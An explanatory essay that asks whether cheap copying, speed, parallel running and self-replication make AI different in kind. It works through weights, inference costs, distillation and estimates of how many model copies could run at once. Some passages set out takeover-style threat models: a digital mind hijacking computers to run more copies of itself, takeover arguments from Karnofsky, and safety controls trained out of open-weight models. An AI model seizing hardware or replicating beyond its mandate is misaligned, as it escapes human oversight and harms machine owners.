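# Copying, speed and self-replication: do they make AI different in kind from earlier tools?

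## The claim that AI is unlike earlier tools

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from training on large amounts of data, rather than from rules written by a programmer as in older software. The trained model is a file. Anyone who has the file can copy it, run many copies at once and, on fast enough computers, have them work faster than people do. A model that can operate a computer might also copy itself. Some writers conclude that AI is a new kind of thing, which could come to outnumber people. Others answer that books, software, factory machines and computer worms each had some of these properties long ago, and that AI only has more of them.

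A firm that needs a thousand more engineers must find them, hire them away from other employers and train them in its own methods, which takes months at best. If the country has too few engineers, educating more takes a generation. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) put the time before a child can do productive work at close to two or even three decades, and the average cost of raising one in the United States over 18 years at 216,000 to 252,000 dollars. If a model can do the same engineering work, a firm with enough computers available can start a thousand more copies in an afternoon, all equally well trained.

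The comparison assumes that the model can do the work and that there are computers to run it on. Whether a model can do a given engineer's work varies by task and changes from month to month. The need for computers is more lasting, because it follows from what a model consists of and what running one involves.

### Weights, training and running

Most of today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units with connections from each layer to the next. Each connection has a numerical strength, called a weight, which is set during training. The training program feeds the network an example, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It then repeats this with billions or trillions of further examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) estimates that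 the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The money spent on training an AI model buys a very long list of numbers, called weights. The weights and a small program that specifies how to combine them with an input make up the model. A copy of the weights file therefore contains everything that training put into the original, without anyone having to repeat the training.

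A language model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. Bowdoin College's *AI Glossary* defines a token as typically four characters of English, or about three quarters of a word, so a 750-word letter comes to roughly a thousand tokens. Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, produces text one token at a time. The computer converts the request into tokens, runs them through the model's weights to get the next token of the answer, adds that token to the text, and goes through the weights again for the one after. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand such rounds, and the chips are busy throughout.

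In *An opinionated glossary of AI*, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni calls training a one-time cost and inference a cost that goes on forever. He writes that a single answer costs less than a cent, but models produce billions of answers daily. He cites an estimate by the consultancy Deloitte that inference takes about two thirds of all AI computing in 2026, up from one third in 2023. The price of less than a cent applies to short answers. "Reasoning" models, which produce intermediate steps before they answer, need more computing at the time of use, as Bengio and colleagues note, and a model that works on software for hours uses far more tokens than one that answers a question about train times.

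The word "copy" can mean a stored copy or a running copy. A stored copy is a duplicate of the model's weights kept as a file. Stored copies take up disk space but do no work without chips to run them, however many there are. A running copy is one instance of the model working on its own task, and it needs chips for as long as it runs. You can infer little about the number of one from the number of the other. A company with a single stored copy and enough chips can have a thousand running copies, each working on a different text and so producing different output. People who call AI free to copy are right about stored copies, but a workforce or population of AIs consists of running copies, which cost money every minute.

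Who can hold a stored copy depends on the developer. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Others keep the weights private and let customers send requests over the internet to copies running on machines the developer controls, so customers can use the model without possessing it.

### The advantages that Bostrom and Sotala listed

The argument that AI is unlike earlier tools rests mostly on four properties. Cheap copying means that a model's weights can be duplicated for almost nothing. Speed means that a copy finishes a piece of work sooner than a person would. Parallel running means that many copies work at once, on separate tasks or on parts of one. Self-replication means that a system makes a working copy of itself without a person carrying out the steps, and that the copy can do the same. In 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun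 Microsystems, based a well-known warning about new technologies on self-replication.

The standard statement of the claim about copying, speed and parallel running is a list in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints the list, which has five entries for hardware and five for software. On the hardware side, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Signals can travel at the speed of light in a computer but at no more than 120 metres a second along a nerve, so a computer the size of a dwarf planet could pass signals between its parts as quickly as a large brain does. A computer's parts don't have to fit inside a skull, so it can have more of them. It can also store more, and it doesn't tire after a few hours or decay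 after a few decades, as a brain does.

The software entries are about what people, or the program itself, can do with code. They can duplicate it, and they can edit it and see what happens, which is hard to do with a living brain. A group of identical copies with a common goal, which Bostrom calls a "copy clan", would avoid the quarrels and conflicting interests of human groups. A billion copies might share each hour's lessons by exchanging data files, though Bostrom adds that this requires a common memory format. Designers could also add specialised modules for programming or business strategy, much as evolution gave people specialised machinery for vision.

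The often-repeated figure that a microprocessor is ten million times faster than a neuron is a poor guide to speed of thought, because it compares only components. A model needs an enormous number of arithmetic operations for every token, and, as Bostrom explains, a brain makes up for slow neurons by using billions of them at once. He also granted in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers.

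Bostrom writes in his entry on duplication that one can make arbitrarily many copies "to fill the available hardware base", so the number that can run depends on the available chips. In another text, he writes that each new copy can begin with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated, whereas a human child begins with none of its parents' knowledge.

Sotala had covered much of the same ground two years earlier, under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning that a machine might not share. His paper better explains the difference between speed and parallel running. A mind that takes its steps ten per cent faster than another gains more than a month of thinking time over a year. Extra processors do not reliably give the same gain, because of Amdahl's law. If n processors can share a fraction f of a job and the rest has to happen in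 sequence, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1/((1 − f) + f/n). With nine tenths of the work shared among a thousand processors, the job goes a little under ten times faster, and adding more processors will never get it past ten. The same limit applies to a thousand copies of a model sharing a job.

Sotala writes that the size of a digital population depends mainly on hardware, whereas the size of a human population depends mainly on resources such as food and medicine. Following the economist Robin Hanson, he adds that copying would stop when the wage a copy can earn falls to the cost of the hardware it runs on, since until then it pays to start another. Human populations cannot adjust this quickly, because people have to be raised.

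Neither list has an entry for self-replication. Bostrom does not specify who does the duplicating, and in the firm with the thousand engineers a person does it. Sotala comes closer, because he asks how a digital mind might get hardware for its copies and answers that it could buy computers or break into them. He estimates that there would be room for about 12,000 copies if the mind could capture as many machines as the best malware authors of the day, each machine was a hundred times as powerful as a personal computer of 2012, and the mind needed 10^13 FLOP a second to run (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer). That estimate is consistent with the largest network of hijacked computers he cites, which had 350,000 machines.

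The estimate depends on how much computing one mind needs, which nobody knew. For an AI built from scratch, Sotala quotes figures of 10^11 and 10^14 FLOP a second, which would allow 1.2 million and 1,200 copies by the same calculation. For a faithful emulation of a human brain, the lowest figure he quotes is 10^18, and the whole hijacked network could not run a single copy at that rate.

Sotala also answers an objection from Bach (2010), who argued that corporations, governments, churches and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI with general abilities would increase the power of organisations without changing its nature. Sotala replies that an organisation gains parallel capacity when it hires but cannot make its members think faster, and that it becomes less efficient, and easier for factions to capture, as it grows. The second half of this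 reply holds only if copies of a mind co-operate as smoothly as he supposes, which he had no way to test. Both he and Bostrom were writing before today's language models existed, about minds with at least human abilities, and Sotala's include "uploads", human minds transferred to a computer.

### Three senses of "different in kind"

Bach and Sotala disagree partly because "different in kind" has more than one meaning. Separating three meanings helps sort the arguments, though neither Bostrom nor Sotala makes this division.

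In its plainest sense, the claim is that AI has a property no earlier tool had. A single precedent is enough to refute this. People have copied software at almost no cost for decades, and a pocket calculator does sums faster than any person, so neither cheap copying nor speed is new in itself. A defender can instead say that nothing before AI had all four properties together, or had them while doing general intellectual work. That is harder to refute, but most inventions combine old properties in a new way, and the combination matters only if it does something that the parts did not.

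A difference in kind can also be a threshold, an amount of some old property beyond which the whole behaves differently. The usual example is a nuclear chain reaction. Each uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of these split further atoms. If every hundred splittings cause ninety more on average, a reaction that starts with a thousand dies out within a hundred rounds. If they cause a hundred and ten, it grows to nearly fourteen million splittings per round in the same time. Each atom behaves the same way in both cases, and the only difference is that more uranium has been brought together. Someone making this kind of argument about AI can concede that all of its properties are old, but must then show where the threshold lies and give evidence that AI has crossed it or will. For a program that copies itself, the threshold is the same as for uranium, an average of one successor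 each.

The remaining sense is that each additional unit no longer needs a person. A second excavator needs a second driver. A second copy of a spreadsheet program takes no work to make, but it sits idle until a second person opens it. If a running copy of a model can do an engineer's job unattended, a firm can increase its output without adding staff, which is why the example of the thousand engineers is striking. The claim is weaker the more time people spend instructing the copies, checking their work and correcting it. Even if it holds, people are still needed to make the chips, build the data centres and keep the power on.

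Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that AI differs from earlier technology because so many copies of it could run. He makes this case in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on Cold Takes, and in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2023), *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, also holds that AI breaks with earlier technology, as does Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). The investor Marc Andreessen and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as one more technology that people build and can control.

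## Copying a trained model

To copy a trained model, a computer duplicates the weights file number by number, as it would duplicate a photograph. The copy has the original's faults as well as its skills. If the original misreads a certain kind of contract or refuses certain requests because of its training, so does the copy. Given the same text, the original and the copy produce the same probabilities for the next token, apart from tiny rounding differences between chips. Their answers can still differ, because the program that runs a model usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones.

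A model's weights ordinarily stay fixed while it runs, so the weights file does not include anything a running copy has read or worked out since it started. That information exists as text, which the program feeds back through the weights for each new token. An engineer who wants a second running copy that knows a project as well as the first must therefore copy that text too.

This lets an operator save a running copy, switch it off and restart it a month later at the same point, on different machines. The operator can also branch it. If a model has spent an hour reading a large program to find a fault, the operator can start ten running copies from the saved text, let each try a different repair, and keep the best. No firm can do this with an engineer who has just spent a week learning a project. But programmers have long done it with ordinary software, and so does anyone who reloads a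 saved computer game. Restarting also doesn't undo what a running copy did outside its own text, such as sending an email.

### A worked example

The French AI company Mistral released a preview of its model Mistral Large 4 on 6 October 2026 and then trained it for three more weeks. On 29 October it published the improved version's weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Developers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, which in practice means its number of weights, and Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion.

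At one byte per parameter, the file is 1.05 terabytes. The Polish technology site Spider's Web also reports, in *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), that the official version at this precision is more than a terabyte. The file's 8.4 trillion bits take 14 minutes to cross a 10-gigabit-per-second link of the kind data centres use, and about 23 hours to download over a 100-megabit-per-second home connection. The French journalist Vincent Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that Mistral used 3,800 Nvidia chips to train the model, so copying it takes far fewer resources than training it, even over the home connection.

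The saved state of a running copy is much smaller than the weights file. Mistral Large 4 accepts up to a million tokens of text at a time, or about four megabytes at four characters a token. Its weights file is about 260,000 times larger.

Running the model takes much more equipment. Each new token requires another pass through the weights, so they have to be held in the fast memory attached to the chips. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the 1,050 gigabytes of weights need at least 14 chips, which leaves little memory for the text. Several running copies can share one loaded set of weights, up to a limit that depends on the chips, but even a single copy needs all 14.

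Mistral Large 4 uses a mixture-of-experts design, which reduces the arithmetic needed to run it but not the memory. The model consists of many specialised parts, and only about 52 billion of its parameters, one in twenty, are active for any given piece of text. The others must still be in memory because different inputs use different parts, as Spider's Web explains.

People can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely, but unlike an exact duplicate of the official file, the result is a different and possibly worse model. Mistral's own compressed version, at about four bits per weight, is around 610 gigabytes and needs four of Nvidia's newer and larger B200 or B300 chips, according to Lautier. Lautier claims in his headline that no Mac can run the model, but Spider's Web reports that the Hugging Face team ran it on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, at about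 15 tokens a second. The two accounts are compatible if the team used one of the smaller files made by outside programmers, the smallest of which are between 230 and 300 gigabytes. Lautier adds that nobody has published a measurement of what this extra compression loses.

Lautier also gives Mistral's price for running the model on its own machines as 0.70 dollars per million tokens read and 2.10 dollars per million written. Reading ten million tokens and writing one million therefore costs 9.10 dollars. Repeating the job costs another 9.10 dollars, although the weights cost nothing extra.

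### Romer on goods that many people can use at once

Economists had terms for this pattern before AI models existed. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Paul Romer calls a good rival if one person's use of it prevents another's, and nonrival if one person's use in no way limits another's. A loaf of bread is rival, for example, while a recipe is nonrival. He separately calls a good excludable if its owner can stop others from using it, which depends on both law and technology.

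Romer's example of a nonrival good is the design of a hard disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, then builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To make 200,000, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. Multiplying the rival inputs X by λ while holding the nonrival inputs A fixed therefore multiplies output F by λ, or F(A, λX) = λF(A, X). If the firm also improves the design, output rises by more. Doubling the engineering hours raises each drive's capacity from 20 to 30 megabytes, so a firm that doubles everything produces three times as much storage.

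For an AI model, A is the weights, and X is the chips, buildings and electricity. Twice as many chips can do twice as much work with the same weights. Further training improves every copy made afterwards. Mistral paid once for the three extra weeks of training, however many copies people run. It reports that they raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test in which a model tries to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, from 28 to 41 per cent.

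Romer contrasts the design with a human skill, the ability to add. That skill is rival, because the person who has it cannot be in two places or solve many problems at once. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, and a person's skills are lost when they die. His model of economic growth therefore treats skills and designs as separate inputs. A trained model doesn't fit neatly into either category. Its weights cost almost nothing to copy, like a design, but they are used to perform tasks, as a skill is. Running the model is partly rival, because a chip working on one task has less capacity for others.

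### Books, programs and models

A medical textbook is nonrival too. A million people can read the same text, and a digital edition costs almost nothing to copy. But a patient needs someone with the skill to apply what the book says, and each doctor takes years to train.

A program can supply some of that skill. A dosage calculator can correctly apply a rule that the nurse using it has never seen. But it does only that, and it gives an error or a wrong answer for a patient its programmer did not foresee. A language model can take a description of the case in ordinary words, relate it to what it learned from medical texts, and also write the dosage calculator. On this view, a person who copies a model copies both the knowledge and the skill needed to use it.

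The contrast with books holds up well, but the contrast with software is weaker. In 1990, when Romer used the ability to add as an example, cheap pocket calculators could already add. Software had already turned some human skills into nonrival goods, and chess programs could beat the people who wrote them. A model is also a fixed procedure in the strict sense, since the computer does the same arithmetic with the same weights for every request. Storing learned skill in a file is not new either, since banks in the 1990s used small neural networks to read handwritten amounts on cheques.

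Older software lacked breadth because programmers can only write down procedures that somebody can state. Nobody can state the steps for writing a tactful letter or seeing what a confused customer wants, but training produces a usable version of such skills without anyone stating them. This greatly widens the range of skills that people can store in a file, though it doesn't show that a file can hold all of them.

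A copied model's skill is also less dependable than a calculator's. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's changes to their code, and that this is the highest score among open-weight models. If most of a model's work on a hard task is not good enough, somebody has to tell the good from the bad, and a user who can't do that is in the same position as the untrained reader with the textbook. It is fair to describe the model as a trained reader for tasks it does reliably, but on other tasks each additional running copy gives people more work to check.

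### Hinton's mortal and immortal computers

Digital computers follow their instructions exactly, so the same model can run on any number of physically different machines. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton calls such a model immortal because if one machine breaks, the model can still run on another. Following instructions this exactly requires chips that use a lot of energy and are manufactured very precisely.

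Engineers could give up exact copying. Hinton describes low-power analog hardware that computes with continuous physical quantities, such as voltages, instead of ones and zeros, and that learns to exploit the quirks of its own components. No two such devices would be quite alike, so the settings learned on one would be useless on another. He calls this computation mortal because the learned knowledge is lost when the device stops working. A newer device could learn from an older one only by imitating its outputs, roughly as a pupil learns from a teacher, and Hinton calls education "a slow and painful process".

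Brains are mortal in this sense, so Hinton's distinction gives a physical reason for what Romer observed about the ability to add. Hinton also argues that digital systems are probably far better than brains at acquiring knowledge, largely because identical copies can pool what they learn. That forecast is a separate question from immortality, which every digital program already has. A payroll system from 1985 is immortal as long as somebody keeps the file and a machine that can run it. Trained models get this property from the digital computer and extend it to learned skill. A developer can still end a model's existence by deleting every stored copy, which is much easier while there is only one holder.

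### Secrecy and licences

Anyone who has a model's file can easily copy it, so developers who want to limit copying have to restrict access to the file. Romer used program code as his example of a nonrival good that an owner can still make excludable, through law or encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI rely mainly on keeping the weights of their leading models secret. This protection depends on the security around the file, because anyone who stole it would have the same model as the developer.

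Mistral relies on a licence. According to Lautier, anyone may use the weights of Large 4, change them and build them into a product, but a company that wants to resell access to the model as a service needs Mistral's agreement. Terms like these matter to firms that Mistral could take to court, but they are no technical obstacle to running the file.

### Distillation, or copying by imitation

A competitor without the weights can still send a model questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. This is Hinton's teaching by imitation, carried out between digital machines. AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller versions that are cheaper to run. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission, in over 16 million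 exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, an existing model from the Chinese company Alibaba, a little further. The example comes from *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report that The Straits Times published in November 2026. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that this kind of training, called distillation, had spread from research into ordinary industrial use.

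Distillation produces an imperfect copy. The new model, or student, learns only from the answers that the original model, or teacher, gave to a set of questions, so skills that the questions didn't cover don't carry over. The student also has its own weights from earlier training and needs chips for the additional training. Reuters concludes that distillation can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Anthropic says a student is unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards.

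Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Much of the evidence for the large covert campaigns comes from the American companies that say they are the victims. In October, IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relayed a report that both firms had trained their latest models largely on the outputs of OpenAI's flagship model, and noted that nobody had published server logs or training data to confirm it. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their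 terms of use.

Developers can make distillation harder by hiding the model's intermediate reasoning steps, which are more useful for training than the answer alone. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates, from what it calls early evidence, that the company's new methods reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99 per cent. Anonymous sources in the October report said the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers towards OpenAI's models.

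### Released weights cannot be recalled

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can remove the file from its own page, but people who have already downloaded it can keep their copies and pass them on. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that users of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can run it without the developer and train it further to remove its safety controls. OpenAI can close the account of someone it catches misusing ChatGPT, but Z.ai cannot cut off access to a copy on somebody else's machine.

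Other people can therefore change the safeguards in a released model. Mistral says that Large 4 refused an average of 96.6 per cent of malicious requests in its tests, which it calls the highest rate it has measured among open models. The tests covered the model as Mistral published it, not versions that other people have altered.

Printed books and leaked programs are as hard to recall as a downloaded model, so this problem is also an old one. It matters more for a model to the extent that the file holds skill as well as information. Downloaded copies are also hard to correct. If Mistral finds a fault in Large 4, it can replace the model on its own machines, but people who downloaded the October file will have the fault until they choose to replace the file.

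## How many copies can run at once

A company can store as many copies of a model as it likes, but it can run only as many as its chips have room for. Suppose the chips can do C operations a second, the company keeps a share u of that capacity busy, and one running copy needs r operations a second. The number of copies running at once is then

N = C × u / r

Of these, C is the easiest to find. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and analysts convert other chips into "H100 equivalents" by comparing their published speeds with the H100's. The share in use, u, is always well below one, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, results from other chips, or requests from customers. Each copy needs r operations a second, which is the number of operations per token times the number of tokens a second. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects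 data on AI and the computing behind it, estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, takes 100 to 600 billion operations per token. A copy producing 50 tokens a second therefore needs 5 to 30 trillion operations a second, and an H100 working at a tenth of its top speed could run about 7 to 40 copies. If each copy ran twice as fast, the chip could run only about half as many.

The formula counts only arithmetic, but memory can run out first. Mistral Large 4 uses about 52 billion of its parameters for each token, which takes about 104 billion operations at two per parameter. The 14 H100s that hold its weights could therefore do the arithmetic for more than 500 copies at the same speed and the same tenth of capacity. But each running copy also stores intermediate results for all the text it has read, and these take up far more memory than the text itself. The 14 chips have only about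 70 gigabytes to spare, which copies working on long documents would fill long before there were 500 of them. Epoch's researchers allow for this by lowering u.

### Karnofsky's several hundred million

In a 2022 essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could outnumber people. He imagines that around 2036 a developer trains an AI that can do anything a person working remotely could do. He assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP a second. These numbers come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, who used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing such a system would need. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of work by a single copy. Karnofsky concludes that the developer could use the computing power that trained the model to run several hundred million copies for about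 a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google and, by his count, 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

The division gives an amount of work in copy-years. The number of copies that can run at once also depends on how long the training took. If it took T seconds, the chips delivered 10^30/T FLOP per second and can run 10^16/T copies. If training took a year, that is about 317 million copies. Doing the same training in three months requires four times as many chips, which can run about 1.3 billion copies. If training took two years, the number falls to about 160 million.

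The result is very sensitive to its two inputs, which no one can measure yet. Karnofsky assumes that running a copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate, so using her figure would cut the number of copies tenfold for the same training run. He says her central assumptions would still strengthen his point, because they also have such an AI arriving later, after a larger training run. Conversely, if engineers learned to train the same AI with a hundredth of the computing, its developer would own a hundredth as many chips at launch and could run a hundredth as many copies.

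Karnofsky regards several hundred million copies as a starting point. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could research ways to run models more cheaply, which would lower r. Both steps assume that the copies do paid work as well as people do, so the calculation then depends on AI's abilities as well as the amount of hardware.

### Epoch's seven million digital workers

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Epoch researchers Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) ask the same question about an existing company and model. They define a digital worker as the amount of AI work that matches one person's working day, on tasks AI can already do. They estimate that OpenAI had the chips for about 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and they call the calculation speculative.

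From press reports, Denain and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has 1.1 million H100 equivalents and uses about 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models for users. At full published speed, these chips would do roughly 8 × 10^25 FLOP a day. The researchers assume that the chips achieve 5 to 30 per cent of that speed, based partly on their calculations for two other models, and arrive at about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is enough for roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

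Usage data provide a check on this estimate. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, and at the previous year's growth rate it would have reached about 4 billion by September. At 4,000 tokens a message, that makes 16 trillion tokens a day. Adding a quarter for companies that use the model through their own software brings the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gives a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

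Converting tokens into workers is much harder. One way is to use the speed of human thought, which Denain and colleagues put at about 380 words a minute. That is about 182,000 words, or 240,000 tokens, over an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token from GPT-5 does as much as a token's worth of human thinking. Sometimes it does more, as in translation, where GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens than a person would at thinking speed.

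AI systems get less done per token on long software jobs. For these, Denain and colleagues use tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically uses between 100,000 and a million tokens on a programming task that takes a person an hour, because it reads files, tries things, gets errors and tries again. Eight such hours take 800,000 to 8 million tokens, so the same 19 trillion tokens equal 2.4 to 24 million workers. The published median of 7 million is close to the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale, so it depends much more on the METR tasks than on the speed of thought.

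Other writers have divided computing power by an estimate of what a human brain uses, without counting tokens. If a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP a second, it uses 8.6 × 10^19 in a day, and OpenAI's 10^25 a day would run about 100,000 brains. The figure is so low partly because this method doesn't account for how much computing power the model uses. A copy of GPT-5 producing tokens at the speed of human thought, about eight a second, would use roughly 1 to 5 trillion FLOP a second, hundreds of times less than the assumed brain. The token methods also divide a full day's output by an eight-hour working day, whereas the brain method has each brain running for 24 hours. With eight-hour shifts, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers.

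Epoch's post describes the brain-based figure as "around 500× smaller" than its own, but its estimate of 7 million is only 70 times the brain-based 100,000. The post's one-line summary also gives "tens of millions" of workers, while the text gives 7 million. An estimate of about 50 million would fit both phrases, so they may be left over from an earlier draft. These errors don't affect the 7 million estimate, but the summary's figure is several times too high.

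The number of running copies also differs from the number of digital workers. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day come to about 220 million a second, so if each copy produced 50 tokens a second, about 4.4 million copies would be running at once. On the METR tasks, a copy working round the clock might do the work of between half a person and five people.

### The same sum with newer data

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a later and better estimate of the chips. It puts OpenAI at 1,743,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 1,251,000 to 2,185,000. The researchers started from OpenAI's disclosure that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, and divided that power among the kinds of chip Nvidia was selling at the time (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on rented computers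 gives 1.64 million. Both figures probably exclude the chips on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter.

OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and running models for users. Half of its 1,743,000 H100 equivalents is about 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in the October calculation. If everything else stays the same, the company could produce about 34 trillion tokens a day and deploy nearly 13 million digital workers. The five developers Epoch tracks (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI) had about 6.1 million H100 equivalents between them, enough for about 45 million digital workers under the same assumptions.

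But other things have changed. The figures for operations per token and tokens per task are for GPT-5, and OpenAI's flagship is now GPT-6 Astra. The message count dates from June 2025, and the share of capacity in use is based on two even older models. Even the chip count is almost a year old. Uncertainty in the chip count moves the answer only between about 9 and 16 million, while the original interval of 400,000 to 300 million spans a factor of 750. Counting chips more carefully therefore won't narrow the interval much. To do that, someone would have to measure how many tokens current models use on a broad sample of real jobs.

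H100 equivalents also understate how much the hardware has improved for this purpose. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* shows that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that use software to work through a task in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch's index of this capacity assumes that each copy holds 262,000 tokens of earlier text in memory, a load that especially suits the newest chips. Nvidia's GB300 runs eight times as many such copies as the older H200. When Epoch tested the index on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the calculated throughput, so the index is a guide to potential throughput.

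Actual traffic has grown as well. PitchBook (2026) reports that customers' programs send more than 15 billion tokens a minute through OpenAI's models, or about 22 trillion a day, not counting people typing into ChatGPT. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reports 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across the company's products, seven times as many as a year earlier. Dividing these totals by 240,000 to get a number of workers would be a mistake, because they include text that models read, which costs much less than text they write. The Decoder also objected that an earlier Google total mostly measures computing effort.

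The blog post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (01.me, 2026) gives a far lower estimate of 6.8 million AI employees worldwide in early 2026. One of its three methods divides what customers pay for AI services, roughly 90 billion dollars a year, by the cost of an AI employee. The post's AI employee uses 57.6 million tokens a month, or nearly 3 million a working day, which is well inside the range from METR's tasks. The spending method counts the labour that customers buy today, whereas Epoch counts the labour the hardware could supply if there were enough suitable work.

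### Forecasts for 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in April 2025, describes a leading company running many AI researchers at once by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) sets out the calculations behind it in *Compute Forecast*. He expects the company to have 15 million H100 equivalents in the last quarter of 2027 and to use 6 per cent of them to run the researchers, mostly on chips designed for the purpose. His summary gives about a million copies, each thinking at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. His table for the same quarter gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, or about 320 words. The total output in the summary is 2.6 times higher than in the table, and Dean does not explain the difference.

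The table's copies would produce about 22 trillion tokens a day, only slightly more than OpenAI's estimated output in the autumn of 2025. The forecast is dramatic because he expects each token to be worth much more. He assumes a model better than any human researcher. It is so large that each token takes several times as much computing as one from GPT-5, and he gives it only a small part of the company's chips.

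Dean's hardware forecast has held up so far. He expected the leading company to average a million H100 equivalents over 2025, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI grew from 386,000 to 1,743,000 over that year. He expected 18 million worldwide by the end of the year, and Epoch counts about 20 million sold. But his forecast for the number of copies also depends on the model, and he warns that those parts of the forecast depend far more on AI improving as fast as it does in the scenario.

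In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run "millions of instances" of it, at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He gave little support for the number beyond saying that it matched the computing clusters expected by about 2027, but Karnofsky's method gives a similar number if the training run is smaller than the one Karnofsky assumed. Dean forecasts 2 × 10^28 FLOP for a model in training from April 2026 to March 2027. Dividing that by Karnofsky's 10^14 FLOP a second per copy gives about 6 million copy-years, or about 6 million copies at once, since the training takes about a year. Karnofsky's estimate of hundreds of millions uses a training run fifty times larger.

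Epoch's newest estimate covers the whole industry. Li and Bye (2026) base *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, because every running copy needs some and its makers cannot produce enough. From projected shipments for 2025 to 2027, they work out how many chips manufacturers can build and how many agents those chips could run. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on the most capable models, or billions on efficient open ones. Even the lower end is well above the 6 million that Karnofsky's method gives for one company's training cluster, as expected, because it counts several years of the world's chip production. Li and Bye add that delays in building data centres could postpone when all this hardware is running.

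### Heavier computation per task

All these calculations treat r as a property of the model, but developers can also choose to use more computing on each task, as they do with reasoning models. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that if the first system to match human experts does so by using an enormous amount of computing on every task, its developer will be able to run few copies at launch, and each may cost more than the expert does. A thousandfold rise in computing per task would cut Karnofsky's 300 million copy-years to 300,000. Ord concludes that the arrival of such a system would have less impact than people assumed when they expected a huge workforce to appear overnight.

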